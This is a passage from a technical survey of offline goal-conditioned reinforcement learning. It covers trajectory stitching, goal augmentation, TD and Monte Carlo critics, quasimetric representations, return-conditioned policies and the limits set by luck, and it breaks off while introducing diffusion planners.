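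In the five-state example, we might draw state 2, the action "up" and goal 3. State 3 also occurs in the run from 1 to 4, so it can act as the waypoint, and state 4, which comes after it in that run, can become the new goal. This gives an example with the action "up" in state 2 under goal 4, which is the missing label. The change requires no value estimates and takes about five lines of code.

The new examples improved both RvS and Decision Transformer on five of the six point and ant tasks. Of four image-based tasks, one of which used a return as the command instead of a goal, RvS improved on all and Decision Transformer on three. Success rose by up to a factor of 2.5 across the experiments. The networks and the recordings stayed the same, so the missing pairs of starts and goals must account for a good part of the original failure.

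The method depends on a measure of distance because the waypoint has to be a place from which the agent could have continued. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) points out that goals drawn at random from the whole dataset may be unreachable from a given state. Lei and colleagues tested a method that swaps in random goals from other trajectories, and in two image-based mazes it did worse than Decision Transformer with no new goals.

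Clustering reduces this problem but does not remove it. Two points on opposite sides of a wall are close in a straight line, so they may share a cluster even though the walk between them is long. An action that leads to one side then becomes the label for goals that can be reached only from the other side. This may be why Lei and colleagues found that policies trained with clustering often produced routes that crossed walls. Ghugare and colleagues prove that their method works approximately as intended, but they assume that nearby states are about equally easy to reach, and a wall violates that assumption. Performance improved further when they clustered on the agent's position alone, but this requires knowing in advance which parts of the state matter.

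Each new example also joins only two trajectories, but a long route may need several joins. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) retested the method on four OGBench point mazes with newly collected short recordings. Average success was 31% with plain cloning, 50% with clustering, and 79% when a model trained by TD learning generated the goals instead.

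### Are the remaining successes spurious?

Plain imitation rarely reached the new goals in the rebuilt mazes. Ghugare and colleagues attribute its occasional successes to *spurious relations*, patterns that hold in the recordings and happen to give the right action in the test. They compare this to image recognition, where a classifier may learn to recognize water instead of water birds if most pictures of the birds show water in the background. The classifier should learn to ignore the background, but a policy facing a new start and goal has to use both.

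Ghugare and colleagues tested the explanation in small environments with two actions. In one with five states, they trained ten copies of Decision Transformer that differed only in their random seeds. Three copies reached the new goal. These always went up from the start, whatever the goal, which is the behavior called scene replay in the earlier discussion of robot arms. The seven that failed always went right when given that goal, whatever the state, which is command retrieval. When the researchers changed the recordings so that the correct action at the start depended on the goal, all ten copies failed. In a seven-state environment, the same kind of change reduced successes from ten out of ten to none.

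This is strong evidence about the small environments. The researchers confirmed that varying the input that a copy ignored did not change its outputs, and the success disappeared when they removed the helpful pattern. A policy that had learned that the intermediate state leads to the goal should still have succeeded after that change.

"Spurious" may not be the right word, however. In the five-state example above, "go up from state 2" is a good rule for every goal that the recordings show is reachable from there, including state 4. Extending it to a new goal is ordinary generalization. The policy gets the right answer without using the fact that state 3 leads to state 4, so it has not stitched, but the pattern it used is real. An agent in a maze might likewise learn to move toward the goal, which would work for many new pairs of start and goal but fail where a wall requires a detour.

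*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) studies new combinations of familiar elements within one state, such as the cars, pedestrians and trees around a self-driving car. A diffusion model that imitated successful trajectories generalized better to these combinations than traditional RL methods, whose value estimates became unreliable in unseen states. Imitation can therefore generalize to some new combinations. It fails in the mazes because, although the state and the goal are both familiar, the information connecting them is split across different trajectories.

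Ordinary generalization may also explain why cloning sometimes does fairly well on short recordings. It reached 45% of the goals in the medium ant maze of Park and colleagues, and 67% in a version where the agent sees only images. Ghugare and colleagues believe, based on the small environments, that policies learn spurious relations in the larger mazes. Varying the goal while an agent stands at a junction would test that belief directly. If the agent takes the same action for goals that lie along different corridors, it is ignoring the goal. If it turns towards the goal even where a wall blocks the way, it is probably relying on the goal's direction.

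## What lets a policy join parts of different trajectories?

Clustering can supply the missing label for a trip such as the one from the study to the cellar, but it joins only two trajectories at a time and sometimes joins them through a wall. Researchers have looked for better methods. TD learning could carry information from one trajectory to another, a network could represent places by the travel time between them, and a generative model could propose training goals that no single recording reached. A large enough network might also generalize to new pairs without any special method. Bortkiewicz and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing TD and MC learning with small and large networks on the same tasks.

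### Three regimes and two kinds of test

They distinguish three regimes by what training contains for a start $s$ and a goal $g$:

- *No stitching.* Training contains complete trips, and the test asks for another trip of the same kind.
- *Exact stitching.* One training trip goes from $s$ to a waypoint $w$ and another goes from $w$ to $g$, but none goes from $s$ to $g$. The study and the cellar are such a pair, with the kitchen as the waypoint.
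- *Generalized stitching.* One training trip goes from $s$ to $w'$ and another goes from a different place $w''$ to $g$, with no waypoint in common. The household robot would face this if its run from the study ended on one side of the kitchen and its run to the cellar began on the other.

They also distinguish *closed* tests from *open* ones. In a closed test, the agent can reach the goal using only states that occurred in training. In an open test, good solutions are likely to pass through states that did not occur in training, so an agent that joins the trajectories correctly may still fail because it can't handle an unfamiliar state.

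### The box-moving tasks

The agent moves around a square grid, picks up boxes and puts them down on targets. There are no walls, and the agent never gets stuck because it can lift boxes. States are discrete, so one can tell exactly whether two visited states are the same. The number of states can still be large, since eight boxes on a 5×5 grid have more than a million arrangements.

The *Quarters* task is an example of exact stitching in an open setting. All the boxes start in one quarter of the board. During training, the agent has to move them to an adjacent quarter. In the test, it has to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which it can do by making two familiar transfers in a row.

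In the *Few-to-Many* task, some boxes start on their targets during training, and the agent moves the rest. In the test, every box starts out of place. This setting is closed because the targets are part of the goal, not the state, so an arrangement of boxes looks the same whether or not one of them is on its target.

It is debatable whether Few-to-Many counts as generalized stitching. Bortkiewicz and colleagues classify it that way because no training run begins with every box out of place. Suppose two of three boxes have reached their targets and the third has not moved. An agent can reach this arrangement from the start by moving two boxes and leaving the third in place, which is an ordinary training task. It then only has to move the third box to its target, as it would at the end of an ordinary training run. The start and the goal therefore seem to share a waypoint, and an agent can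 succeed without bridging a gap between trajectories.

Each agent relies on a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of every action for a given state and goal. The agent picks actions partly at random, favoring those with high estimates. Two agents use the TD and MC versions of DQN (deep Q-network), a standard RL method. Two more use the TD and MC versions of C-learning, which treats goal-reaching as a classification problem. The fifth uses contrastive RL, an MC method whose critic learns to tell states that followed an action from randomly chosen ones. The agents learned *online*, collecting their own experience during training. Each was limited to 500 million steps of experience and 5 million network updates.

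### TD learning helps until the agent meets an unfamiliar state

In the Quarters task with one box, the TD version of DQN was nearly perfect in both training and the diagonal test, while contrastive RL and the MC version of C-learning did much worse in the test than in training. This is good evidence for TD learning, because a single box never has to leave familiar states and the two transfers share a waypoint.

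DQN's test success then declined as the researchers added boxes, reaching 0% with four. One cause was that the agent moved a box to the diagonally opposite quarter too early. Suppose two boxes start in the top left and must go to the bottom right. The agent can move both to the top right and then both to the bottom right, so that every step resembles training. But it may instead carry the first box to the bottom right before it fetches the second. This leaves boxes in diagonally opposite quarters, which never happened in training because boxes were only spread over adjacent quarters. The critic's estimates are unreliable there, and the agent chooses poor moves.

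Someone who understood the task might also deliver one box at a time, so the move is not itself a mistake. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence that TD learning failed to pass information between trajectories. It does show that an agent can join familiar transfers and still fail when its own actions lead to a new state.

MC methods did much better in Few-to-Many. When one of three boxes started on its target in training, every method except the MC version of DQN had a fairly small generalization gap. Contrastive RL also did well on a four-box test after training that required moving only three boxes. The gap widened as more boxes started on their targets. Bortkiewicz and colleagues attribute MC DQN's weak result to poor exploration.

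They suggest that the MC methods stitch implicitly, through the way the network represents states. Another difference between the tasks may matter. Few-to-Many changes only the number of trips, each of which is familiar, whereas Quarters requires a diagonal trip that is new even for a single box. An agent that has learned to take any misplaced box to a free target could therefore pass Few-to-Many without connecting segments of a route.

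Park and colleagues provide further evidence about TD learning in the mazes of OGBench, where agents learn *offline*, from fixed recordings. In the large ant maze, success rates with the long and short recordings were as follows:

| Method | How it learns values | Long recordings | Short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned cloning | It learns none | 24% | 3% |
| Contrastive RL | MC | 83% | 11% |
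| GCIVL | TD | 16% | 18% |
| HIQL | TD, as in GCIVL | 91% | 67% |

Contrastive RL loses most of its success when it has to join short recordings, whereas HIQL keeps most of it. GCIVL learns its values in the same way as HIQL but still does poorly. The two differ in how they turn values into actions: HIQL has a two-level policy, in which the upper level picks a subgoal on the way and the lower level heads for it. GCIVL may therefore have learned the necessary information in its values through TD learning, but have a policy that can't use it for distant goals. HIQL's own success rate was only 2% in the giant ant maze.

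### Representations that reflect travel time

A policy might get the benefit of subgoals without choosing any. Suppose the household robot's network converts each commanded goal into a list of numbers, called the goal's *representation*, before choosing an action. If the cellar's representation resembles the kitchen's, a robot in the study will respond to "cellar" much as it would to "kitchen", and it has already learned to get to the kitchen. Once there, it can take the route to the cellar, which it has also learned.

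*Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) adds this idea to plain imitation, without learning values or planning. The method trains an encoder $\phi$ for current states and an encoder $\psi$ for goals. An extra training term makes $\phi(s)$ similar to $\psi$ of a state that came later in the same trajectory, and dissimilar to $\psi$ of states from other trajectories. This pulls both $\psi(\text{kitchen})$ and $\psi(\text{cellar})$ towards $\phi(\text{kitchen})$, so they end up closer to each other. They must not become identical, because a robot in the kitchen still has to act differently depending on whether its goal is the cellar or the terrace. The imitation term preserves these distinctions because it trains the policy to predict the correct action for each goal.

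On OGBench's short recordings, success rose from 45.5% to 60.7% in the medium ant maze and from 3.4% to 12.8% in the large one. Success also rose from 29.0% to 46.1% with a simulated humanoid in the medium maze, but fell from 24.5% to 17.0% in a task where the ant dribbles a ball.

Myers and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, using instructions that combined familiar steps in new ways. The arm completed 88.9% of trials that put similar tasks in sequence, compared with 30% for the best alternative method. When one step depended on another, such as opening a drawer before taking something out, it completed 60%, compared with 33.3%. The same method without the extra training term never got the object out of the drawer. On single-step drawer tasks, the differences between methods were not statistically significant. This suggests that the extra term helped the arm combine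 skills more than it improved the skills themselves.

The extra term uses states from different trajectories only as examples of dissimilar states, even when the robot could easily travel from one to the other. Lawson and colleagues (2025) avoid this with BYOL-γ, a variant of "bootstrap your own latent". From the representation of the current state, the network predicts the representation of a state $k$ steps later in the same trajectory, where $k$ is random and larger values are less likely. BYOL-γ never pushes the representations of different states apart. They show that, in simple cases, the result approximates the *successor representation*, which describes each state by how often the agent will visit every other state from there, counting later visits less.

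They compared it with other methods on eight OGBench tasks, seven of which used short recordings:

| Method | Average without images (5 tasks) | Average with images (3 tasks) | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 21% | 34% | 26% |
| Cloning + next-state prediction | 23% | 32% | 26% |
| Cloning + temporal representation alignment | 26% | 28% | 27% |
| Cloning + TD-trained representation | 32% | 31% | 32% |
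| Cloning + BYOL-γ | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Contrastive RL | 21% | 30% | 25% |

Predicting only the next state barely helped, so the representation has to reflect longer stretches of a trajectory. BYOL-γ also did slightly better than a similar representation trained with TD learning, which suggests that TD learning isn't essential for this benefit. The comparison slightly favors the methods with an extra training term, because the researchers tried four weights for that term and reported results with the best one for each task. With images, the gain over plain cloning was small.

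Every method's success also fell once the goal was more than about four cells away, the length of the training trajectories. It fell most slowly for BYOL-γ, but no method reached the farthest goals in the giant maze.

### From nearby goals to distant ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, turn the waypoint idea into a formal property. A policy is *planning invariant* if it takes the same action for a goal as for a waypoint $w$ that a planner would choose on the way there:

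$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi(a \mid s, w).$$

One way to obtain this is to measure distance with a *quasimetric*. This is a distance that may differ between the outward and return trips but always satisfies the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g).$$

In its recordings, the household robot takes one step from the study to the kitchen and two from the kitchen to the cellar. The triangle inequality then caps the distance from the study to the cellar at three steps, although no recording connects the two rooms. A network's architecture can guarantee this inequality before the network sees any data. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates distance to value by $V_g(s) = V_g(g)\,e^{-d(s,g)}$, so a shorter distance to the goal means a higher value.

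Myers and colleagues prove that if such a policy acts optimally for every start and goal less than some distance $c$ apart, it acts optimally for all starts and goals. A goal up to $2c$ away has a waypoint within $c$ on the shortest route, and the policy takes the same action for both. That action is optimal for the waypoint, so it is optimal for the goal. The argument then repeats for $4c$, $8c$ and so on. The proof requires success at short range from every state, so the result covers new pairs of familiar states but not unfamiliar places.

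Real networks lose some accuracy each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues use $\eta$ for the fraction of success that remains after one doubling. On a simple navigation task, a quasimetric method had $\eta \approx 0.8$, while methods that used straight-line distance between representations had about 0.5. At eight times the original distance, these values would leave 51% and 12.5% of the original success. They call a policy's reach infinite when $\eta$ is at least 0.5, but reach here is a sum over all distances, and success still shrinks towards zero as the goal gets farther away. In a harder test, they trained a simulated ant on goals up to 10 meters away and then tested it on more distant ones. Some methods generalized much better than others, but none generalized perfectly.

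Quasimetrics have had mixed results elsewhere. In Park and colleagues' tests, a quasimetric method reached 84% of goals in the large point maze with short recordings but only 18% in the large ant maze. It reached 9% in a point maze with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, probably because it treats lucky outcomes as dependable. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a quasimetric version of contrastive RL learned more slowly in Few-to-Many and had a wider generalization gap. They think this is because every trip on their board takes as long as the return trip, so allowing distance to differ by direction complicates the method needlessly. Their ordinary version also compares representations by distance, so this result is not evidence against distance-based representations in general.

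*Scaling Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multistep Quasimetric Distances* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2026) combines quasimetrics with Monte Carlo learning. The method fits the distance to what happened many steps later in a recording and uses the triangle inequality to connect recordings. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and also stitched tasks together on a real robot arm.

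A planning-invariant policy can join trajectories without looking ahead. When the robot in the study treats "cellar" like "kitchen", it selects behavior by travel time and reuses what it learned for the kitchen. This is stitching, but not necessarily flexible pursuit. If someone shut the kitchen door, the representation would still link the cellar to the kitchen, and the robot might well push against the door. The maze tests can't rule this out because the walls stay where they were in training.

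### Goals that no recording reached

A further approach keeps the imitation policy and changes its training goals, as clustering does. Lawson and colleagues (2026) call their version TD-Aug. It uses a *geometric horizon model*, which takes a state and an action and generates a state that could follow at some random later time. The model aims to reproduce the futures of the mixture policy, which pools the behavior of everyone who collected data. These futures satisfy

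$$M(\cdot \mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[M(\cdot \mid s',a')\big],$$

where $P$ gives the next state $s'$ and $a'$ is the mixture policy's next action. In other words, the model generates the next state with probability $1-\gamma$ and otherwise generates a state from the future that it predicts one step later. This is TD learning applied to whole states instead of values.

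In the five-state example, going up from state 2 leads to state 3. The mixture policy goes right from state 3 half the time, so the model sometimes generates state 4. This gives the policy the missing training example, "up" in state 2 under goal 4. In practice, Lawson and colleagues simplify the calculation by using the next recorded action as $a'$. This simplification would miss the join in this example, because every recorded run from state 2 also goes up at state 3. In a maze, though, runs often share a stretch of corridor before they separate, and the model can combine their futures there.

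Learning one step at a time also blurred predictions over long distances. TD-Aug therefore jumps several steps ahead in the recording and uses the model to predict from there. The policy then trains on equal numbers of generated and recorded goals.

| Tasks | Plain cloning | Goals from an MC-trained model | TD-Aug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four point mazes | 31% | 37% | 79% |
| Two ant mazes with images | 29% | 40% | 56% |
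| Three manipulation tasks | 13% | Not reported | 52% |

The MC-trained model serves as a control because it also generates new goals, but only ones like those reached within a single recording. It helped far less in the mazes, so most of TD-Aug's gain there must come from connecting recordings. In the giant point maze, TD-Aug scored 54%, while plain cloning and the MC-trained model both scored 0%. In the manipulation tasks, each recording contained one action, such as moving a block or pressing a button, while the tests required several. TD-Aug scored 52% on these tasks, compared with 44% for plain cloning trained on the original, longer recordings. HIQL scored higher than TD-Aug in the image-based mazes, with 69%.

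Generated goals still depend on TD learning here, since it trains the model that generates them. Lawson and colleagues prove that, with a perfect model and only generated goals, the policy weights each recorded action by its value for the goal under the mixture policy. This amounts to one step of RL. In the Bayes formula for OCBC, generated goals replace the chance of reaching $g$ within the same recording with the mixture policy's chance of reaching it. For the missing pair, this raises the chance from zero to a positive value.

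Lei and colleagues try to avoid TD learning. Their policy takes the probability of reaching the goal as an extra input, and at test time it receives the highest probability that the data support. In their five-state example, going up reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and going right reaches it with probability 0, so an input of 1/2 selects "up". However, the method has to estimate that 1/2, and a model that fitted each recording's own future exactly would give 0 for both actions, because no recording connects this start and goal. The method therefore seems to depend on the model generalizing between recordings.

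### Does a larger network help?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that larger critics narrowed the generalization gap in Few-to-Many for both TD and MC learning. The difference between small and large networks was bigger than the difference between the two kinds of learning. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding of Ghugare and colleagues that extra layers did not help Decision Transformer reach new goals. But the experiments differ in several ways:

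| | Ghugare and colleagues | Bortkiewicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged network | A policy that imitates recorded actions | A critic that estimates values |
| Data | Fixed recordings | The agent's own experience during training |
| Size | Three layers, then more | Two layers of 256 units, then eight of 1,024 |
| Test | Goals in a different maze region from the start | More boxes to move, all in familiar states |
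| Effect of size | None | A smaller generalization gap |

Whether the network is an imitation policy or a critic probably matters most. Extra layers don't give an imitation policy the training examples it lacks, but a critic can be trained on states and goals from different trajectories. DQN, for example, takes half of its relabelled goals at random from all recorded states. In the TD version, the resulting estimates can carry information from one trajectory to another, and a larger critic may represent them more accurately. This doesn't explain why the MC methods also improve, since they learn only that the agent failed to reach the random goal in that run. Their gain must come from how larger networks generalize.

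Online learning may contribute too. An agent that overestimates an action will tend to try it and learn from the result, whereas an offline policy can't check its errors. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) also trained agents online, without demonstrations or rewards, so the agents had to explore from scratch. Most RL networks have two to five layers. Increasing the depth to as many as 1,024 layers improved contrastive RL's performance by a factor of 2 to 50 on simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Better exploration could account for part of that improvement, so these results don't measure stitching directly.

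The evidence for scale in the box-moving tasks is also limited. The large critics had a different layer design as well as more units, so size may not explain the whole gain. Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested these critics only in the closed Few-to-Many task, not in the open Quarters task, where a critic would face arrangements of boxes it had never seen.

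## Can a policy achieve a return higher than any in its data?

A user can also set a new goal by asking for more reward than any recorded run earned. If the best recorded episode earned 100 points, no training example pairs any action with a command of 150. Training therefore leaves the policy's response open, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a command an extrapolation request. Whether the policy can meet it depends on what earning 150 points would take:

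- *Better execution.* The recorded player used the right tactics but missed some targets. Doing the same thing more reliably would earn 150.
- *Joining.* One run earned 90 points in the first half of a level and 10 in the second. Another earned 20 and 60. The two good halves add up to 150.
- *The impossible.* The level contains only 120 points. The most we can hope for is that the policy still plays well.

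### Early evidence and later tests

In the original Decision Transformer experiments, Chen and colleagues commanded a wide range of returns and recorded what the policy earned. Higher commands generally produced higher returns on every task, and on Pong the commanded and earned returns matched almost perfectly. On some Atari games, such as Seaquest, this pattern held even for commands above the highest return in the data, so they concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

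Better execution could explain the Seaquest result. The player steers a submarine and scores by shooting sea creatures and rescuing divers, so playing the same way for longer raises the score. There was also plenty of room for improvement, since Decision Transformer scored 2.5 and plain imitation 2.1 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100.

Chen and colleagues also compared Decision Transformer with a policy that imitated only the best tenth of the data. Across eight datasets from simulated robots, six of them in D4RL, Decision Transformer scored 56.1 on average and the imitation policy scored 56.7, so commanding a high return worked about as well as copying the best runs. On Atari games, where data were scarce, Decision Transformer did much better than the imitation policy, so it probably learned something useful from the weaker episodes.

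Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, tested how RvS responds to different commands on simulated walking robots. They commanded returns 70%, 90% and 110% of the way from random to expert performance. The scores below use the same scale, with an expert at 100:

| Robot and data | Command: 70% | Command: 90% | Command: 110% |
|---|---|---|---|
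| HalfCheetah, mediocre runs | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert runs | 85.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Walker, mediocre runs | 70.9 | 72.3 | 68.8 |
| Walker, mediocre and expert runs | 65.1 | 69.2 | 106.2 |

When the data included expert runs, the highest commanded return worked best, probably because it singled those runs out. On HalfCheetah with only mediocre runs, raising the commanded return lowered the return the policy achieved. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) notes that the commanded return should be both large and present in the data, and that a value fixed in advance can't fully satisfy both requirements.

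### Two keys, one in each recording

Ghugare and colleagues used the 3D simulator Miniworld to build a task that requires joining parts of different recordings. The agent sees the world in first person and earns a reward of 1 for each of two keys it picks up. One data-collecting policy picks up only the first key and another picks up only the second, so every recording has a return of 1. In the test, the trained policy is given a target return of 2.

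The command is new at the start, and the policy faces another unfamiliar input after the agent picks up the first key. The program then subtracts 1, leaving a command of 1, but in training an agent that had picked up a key always had 0 left to earn. As with the unseen pairs in the mazes, this combination is missing from the data because no single policy produced it.

This task is one of the four image-based tasks mentioned earlier, on which temporal data augmentation always helped RvS and usually helped Decision Transformer. A joined run that collects both keys has a return of 2, so joining can supply examples for a command that has none in the recordings.

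Success on such a task does not prove that the command guided the policy. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, tested this with a point that moves around a walled area and earns reward only at a goal. In some recordings the point moved up from the test start, and in others it moved from the left side to the goal. RvS combined these routes almost as well as TD methods did. When the researchers added recordings in which the point moved right from the test start, away from the useful route, RvS failed. In the first test, it had followed the usual behavior in the recordings until it reached a place where the command pointed to the goal. Decision Transformer failed even without the added recordings. It also takes the history of the run as input, and every recording with that history continued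 to the top.

### A failure with every action in the data

A dataset can include every action in every state and still not be enough. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, construct a game with two rounds and no chance. In each round, the player chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. One recorded run earns 0 and then 1, and the other earns 1 and then 0. The best possible return is 2, but relabelling gives only these examples:

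| Round | Return still to come | Action to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The one worth 0 |
| 1 | 1 | The one worth 1 |
| 2 | 1 | The one worth 1 |
| 2 | 0 | The one worth 0 |

Both actions in round 1 have the same label, so the labels don't show which is better. Zhou and colleagues assume that a policy given an unseen command mixes the actions recorded in that state. Under this assumption, a policy given a target return of 2 picks the worse action half the time in round 1, so its average return can't exceed 1.5. TD learning solves the game if its updates use the value of the best next action. A further reward of 1 is available in round 2 whatever happens in round 1, so this method values the two opening actions at 1 and 2.

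A real network might extrapolate in some other way, but another of their proofs doesn't need the assumption. It applies to policies that see only the current state and the remaining return. Consider two games with the actions "left" and "right":

- In game A, right pays 1 in round 1 and left pays 1 in round 2. The recorded runs are left-left and right-right.
- In game B, left pays 1 in both rounds. The recorded runs are left-right and right-left.

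Relabelling produces the same examples for both games because it keeps the sum of the later rewards but not when each one arrived. But to earn 2, the player must choose right first in game A and left first in game B. Any policy learned from these examples will therefore average at least half a point less than 2 in one of the games.

Liu and colleagues' partial remedy is to command, at every step, the highest return that any recorded run earned from the current state. In the first game, their method would always command 1 in round 2, which raises the average return from 1 to 1.5, but the choice in round 1 would remain a coin toss. They prove that a version that considers more steps can find the best policy the data support. On nine D4RL datasets, RvS scored a total of 524 with the best of the three fixed commands and 602 with the simple version of their method. In the medium ant mazes, though,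 neither method succeeded in more than 1% of trials.

Zhou and colleagues instead generate new runs with higher returns. They train one model of the environment and another of the recorded behavior, simulate runs with them, and keep those whose predicted return is higher than any in the data. They then train a return-conditioned policy on these runs. They tested the method in a maze where some recorded runs took a detour to the goal and others stopped partway along a shortcut. It averaged a return of 91.5, compared with 57.2 for Decision Transformer and 71.8 for the best recorded run. The method needs accurate simulation. On a pick-and-place task, success fell from 48% to zero when they used a simpler model of the environment.

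### When a policy earns what the user commands

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which a return-conditioned policy achieves a return close to the one commanded. They assume unlimited data and a network that fits it perfectly.

1. *Return coverage.* From every starting state, the recorded behavior earns the commanded return with probability at least $\alpha$.
2. *Near determinism.* At each step, the reward or next state departs from a fixed rule with probability at most $\epsilon$.
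3. *Consistency.* The remaining command falls by each reward that the agent receives.

In an episode of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy's average return then falls short of the command by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

In a deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is 0 and the policy earns the full commanded return, however rare that return is in the data. If the return never occurs in the data, $\alpha$ is 0 and the guarantee no longer applies. The policy could still achieve a return higher than any in its data, but only through how the network generalizes.

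A finite dataset may also lack a return that the recorded policy could earn. In one example, a high return requires repeatedly taking an action that the recorded policy picks only 10% of the time. The number of episodes needed to observe that return grows as $10^{H/2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, which is 10 billion for 20 steps. TD learning avoids this problem because it needs examples of the individual steps, not a complete high-return episode.

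### Why a high return may select luck

When chance matters, a return can occur in the data although no policy can earn it reliably. Suppose one action pays 1 for certain. A gamble pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 0.5 on average. The recorded player chooses each half the time. If we command a return of 10, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(\text{gamble} \mid 10) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0} = 1.$$

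The policy always gambles, and it earns 10 only one time in twenty. Every successful episode contained a decision to gamble and a lucky draw. Imitating these episodes reproduces the decision but, as Russo points out, cannot reproduce the luck.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) proves a general version of this. With unlimited data, a policy can reliably achieve a commanded outcome only if knowing the outcome does not change the odds of the chance events along the way. The gamble violates this condition because it wins 5% of the time overall but 100% of the time in episodes with a return of 10.

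One solution is to group runs by features that don't depend on luck and use each group's average return as the command. In a gambling task where a safe action always earned 1, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02 and this method averaged 1. On Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, Decision Transformer scored 0.80 out of 1 and this method scored 0.99.

Gambling is sometimes the right choice, however. Someone who must repay a debt of 10 tonight should gamble, because the safe action can't produce 10. The policy is likewise taking the only action that can produce the commanded outcome. If the user wanted a high average, they gave the wrong command.

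Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that this defense does not cover. In the data, a player chooses between an action that succeeds 95% of the time and one that succeeds 5% of the time, but picks the better action only 5% of the time. Each action therefore accounts for half of the successful episodes. A policy that imitates those episodes succeeds half the time, although always picking the better action would succeed 95% of the time. The policy often fails to achieve the outcome it was commanded to achieve because it retains too much of the player's habit of picking the worse action.

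### Success conditioning as cautious improvement

That policy is still a large improvement on the recorded player, who succeeded only 9.5% of the time. Russo's 2026 analysis explains how much improvement to expect from *success conditioning*, which means imitating the actions in successful episodes. It depends on how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. Russo calls this *action-influence* and defines it as

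$$\mathcal{I}(s) = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q(s,a)}{\text{mean of } Q(s,a)}\right)^2,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the probability of success after action $a$ in state $s$, and the recorded policy's choices determine how much each action counts. For a single decision, this number is exactly the relative improvement. In the example above it is about 4.26, which matches the rise from 9.5% to 50%. In longer tasks, the relative improvement from each state is at least this large.

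Action-influence also equals how much the policy changes, measured by χ² divergence, a statistical distance. Russo proves that success conditioning achieves the largest estimated improvement possible within a limit on this distance, and that the data determine the limit. The distance penalizes heavy use of actions that were rare in the recordings, so the method is cautious, and when it fails, it does so by hardly changing the policy.

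The result requires that the policy imitate the successful episodes exactly and that success be possible from every state under the recorded behavior. If several policies collected the data, the state may also have to include the history of the run. Commanding a return higher than any the recorded behavior can produce violates the second condition, because there are no successful episodes to imitate. Commanding a lower return doesn't necessarily help. In the first two-round game, both recorded runs earn 1, so with history included in the state, action-influence is zero and the policy doesn't improve.

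The analysis also assumes that each episode either succeeds or fails. To apply it to numerical rewards without changing the objective, Russo counts each episode as a success with a probability proportional to its return. A common alternative is to count every episode above some threshold. We can compare these choices in the gambling example:

| Episodes to imitate | Share choosing the safe action | Average reward |
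|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.75 |
| In proportion to reward | 67% | 0.83 |
| Reward of at least 1 | 95% | 0.98 |
| Reward of 10 | 0% | 0.50 |

A moderate threshold works better than proportional imitation because it separates the two actions more sharply, but a high threshold makes the policy choose the gamble. Russo finds the same pattern with 100 options, 99 with volatile rewards that average 0.5 and one that reliably gives about 0.9.

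Success conditioning can also improve on its original data if the improved policy collects new episodes and the process repeats. Under Russo's conditions, no round makes the policy worse. Progress can still stall because the method doesn't force the policy to try actions it has stopped taking.

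## How do diffusion planners combine constraints, skills and route segments in new ways?

A return is a single number, but a user may have several requirements at once. For example, they might want a robot arm to put the red block above the blue one and the blue one above the green one, when each recording is labeled with only one of these requirements. They might also name a destination farther away than any recorded run went. A *diffusion planner* can attempt both kinds of command. It connects recordings after it receives the command, whereas clustering and TD-Aug put those connections into the training examples.

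### Removing noise from a whole trajectory

An image diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to pictures. To create a new picture, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) treats a trajectory as a picture with one column per time step, where each column lists the state and the action. Its planner, Diffuser, therefore generates the whole plan together instead of one action after another.

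The program sets a goal by writing the current state into the first column and the goal into the last, and it restores both after every denoising step. The network fills in the columns between them, much as photo-editing software fills a gap in a picture. The robot can then follow the whole plan, or take the first action and plan again.

The same network can plan for many goals. In three D4RL mazes, Diffuser scored an average of 120 with a fixed goal and 129 when the goal changed in every episode, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. IQL, an offline RL method, fell from 47 to 17. These results show that Diffuser's plans depend on the commanded goal, but they are weak evidence of stitching because the recordings in these mazes already connect most starts with most goals.

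Decision Diffuser, a planner by Ajay and colleagues, changes the design in two ways. It generates only states, and a second, small network predicts the action that leads from each state to the next. The planner also takes a condition as input, such as a return or a code for a constraint or skill.

### The rule for combining conditions

During training, the program leaves out the condition in a quarter of the examples. The network thus learns two predictions for a noisy trajectory $x$: $\epsilon(x, y)$, the noise it expects under condition $y$, and $\epsilon(x, \varnothing)$, the noise it expects when it knows nothing about the trajectory. *Classifier-free guidance* uses the difference between them to steer each denoising step:

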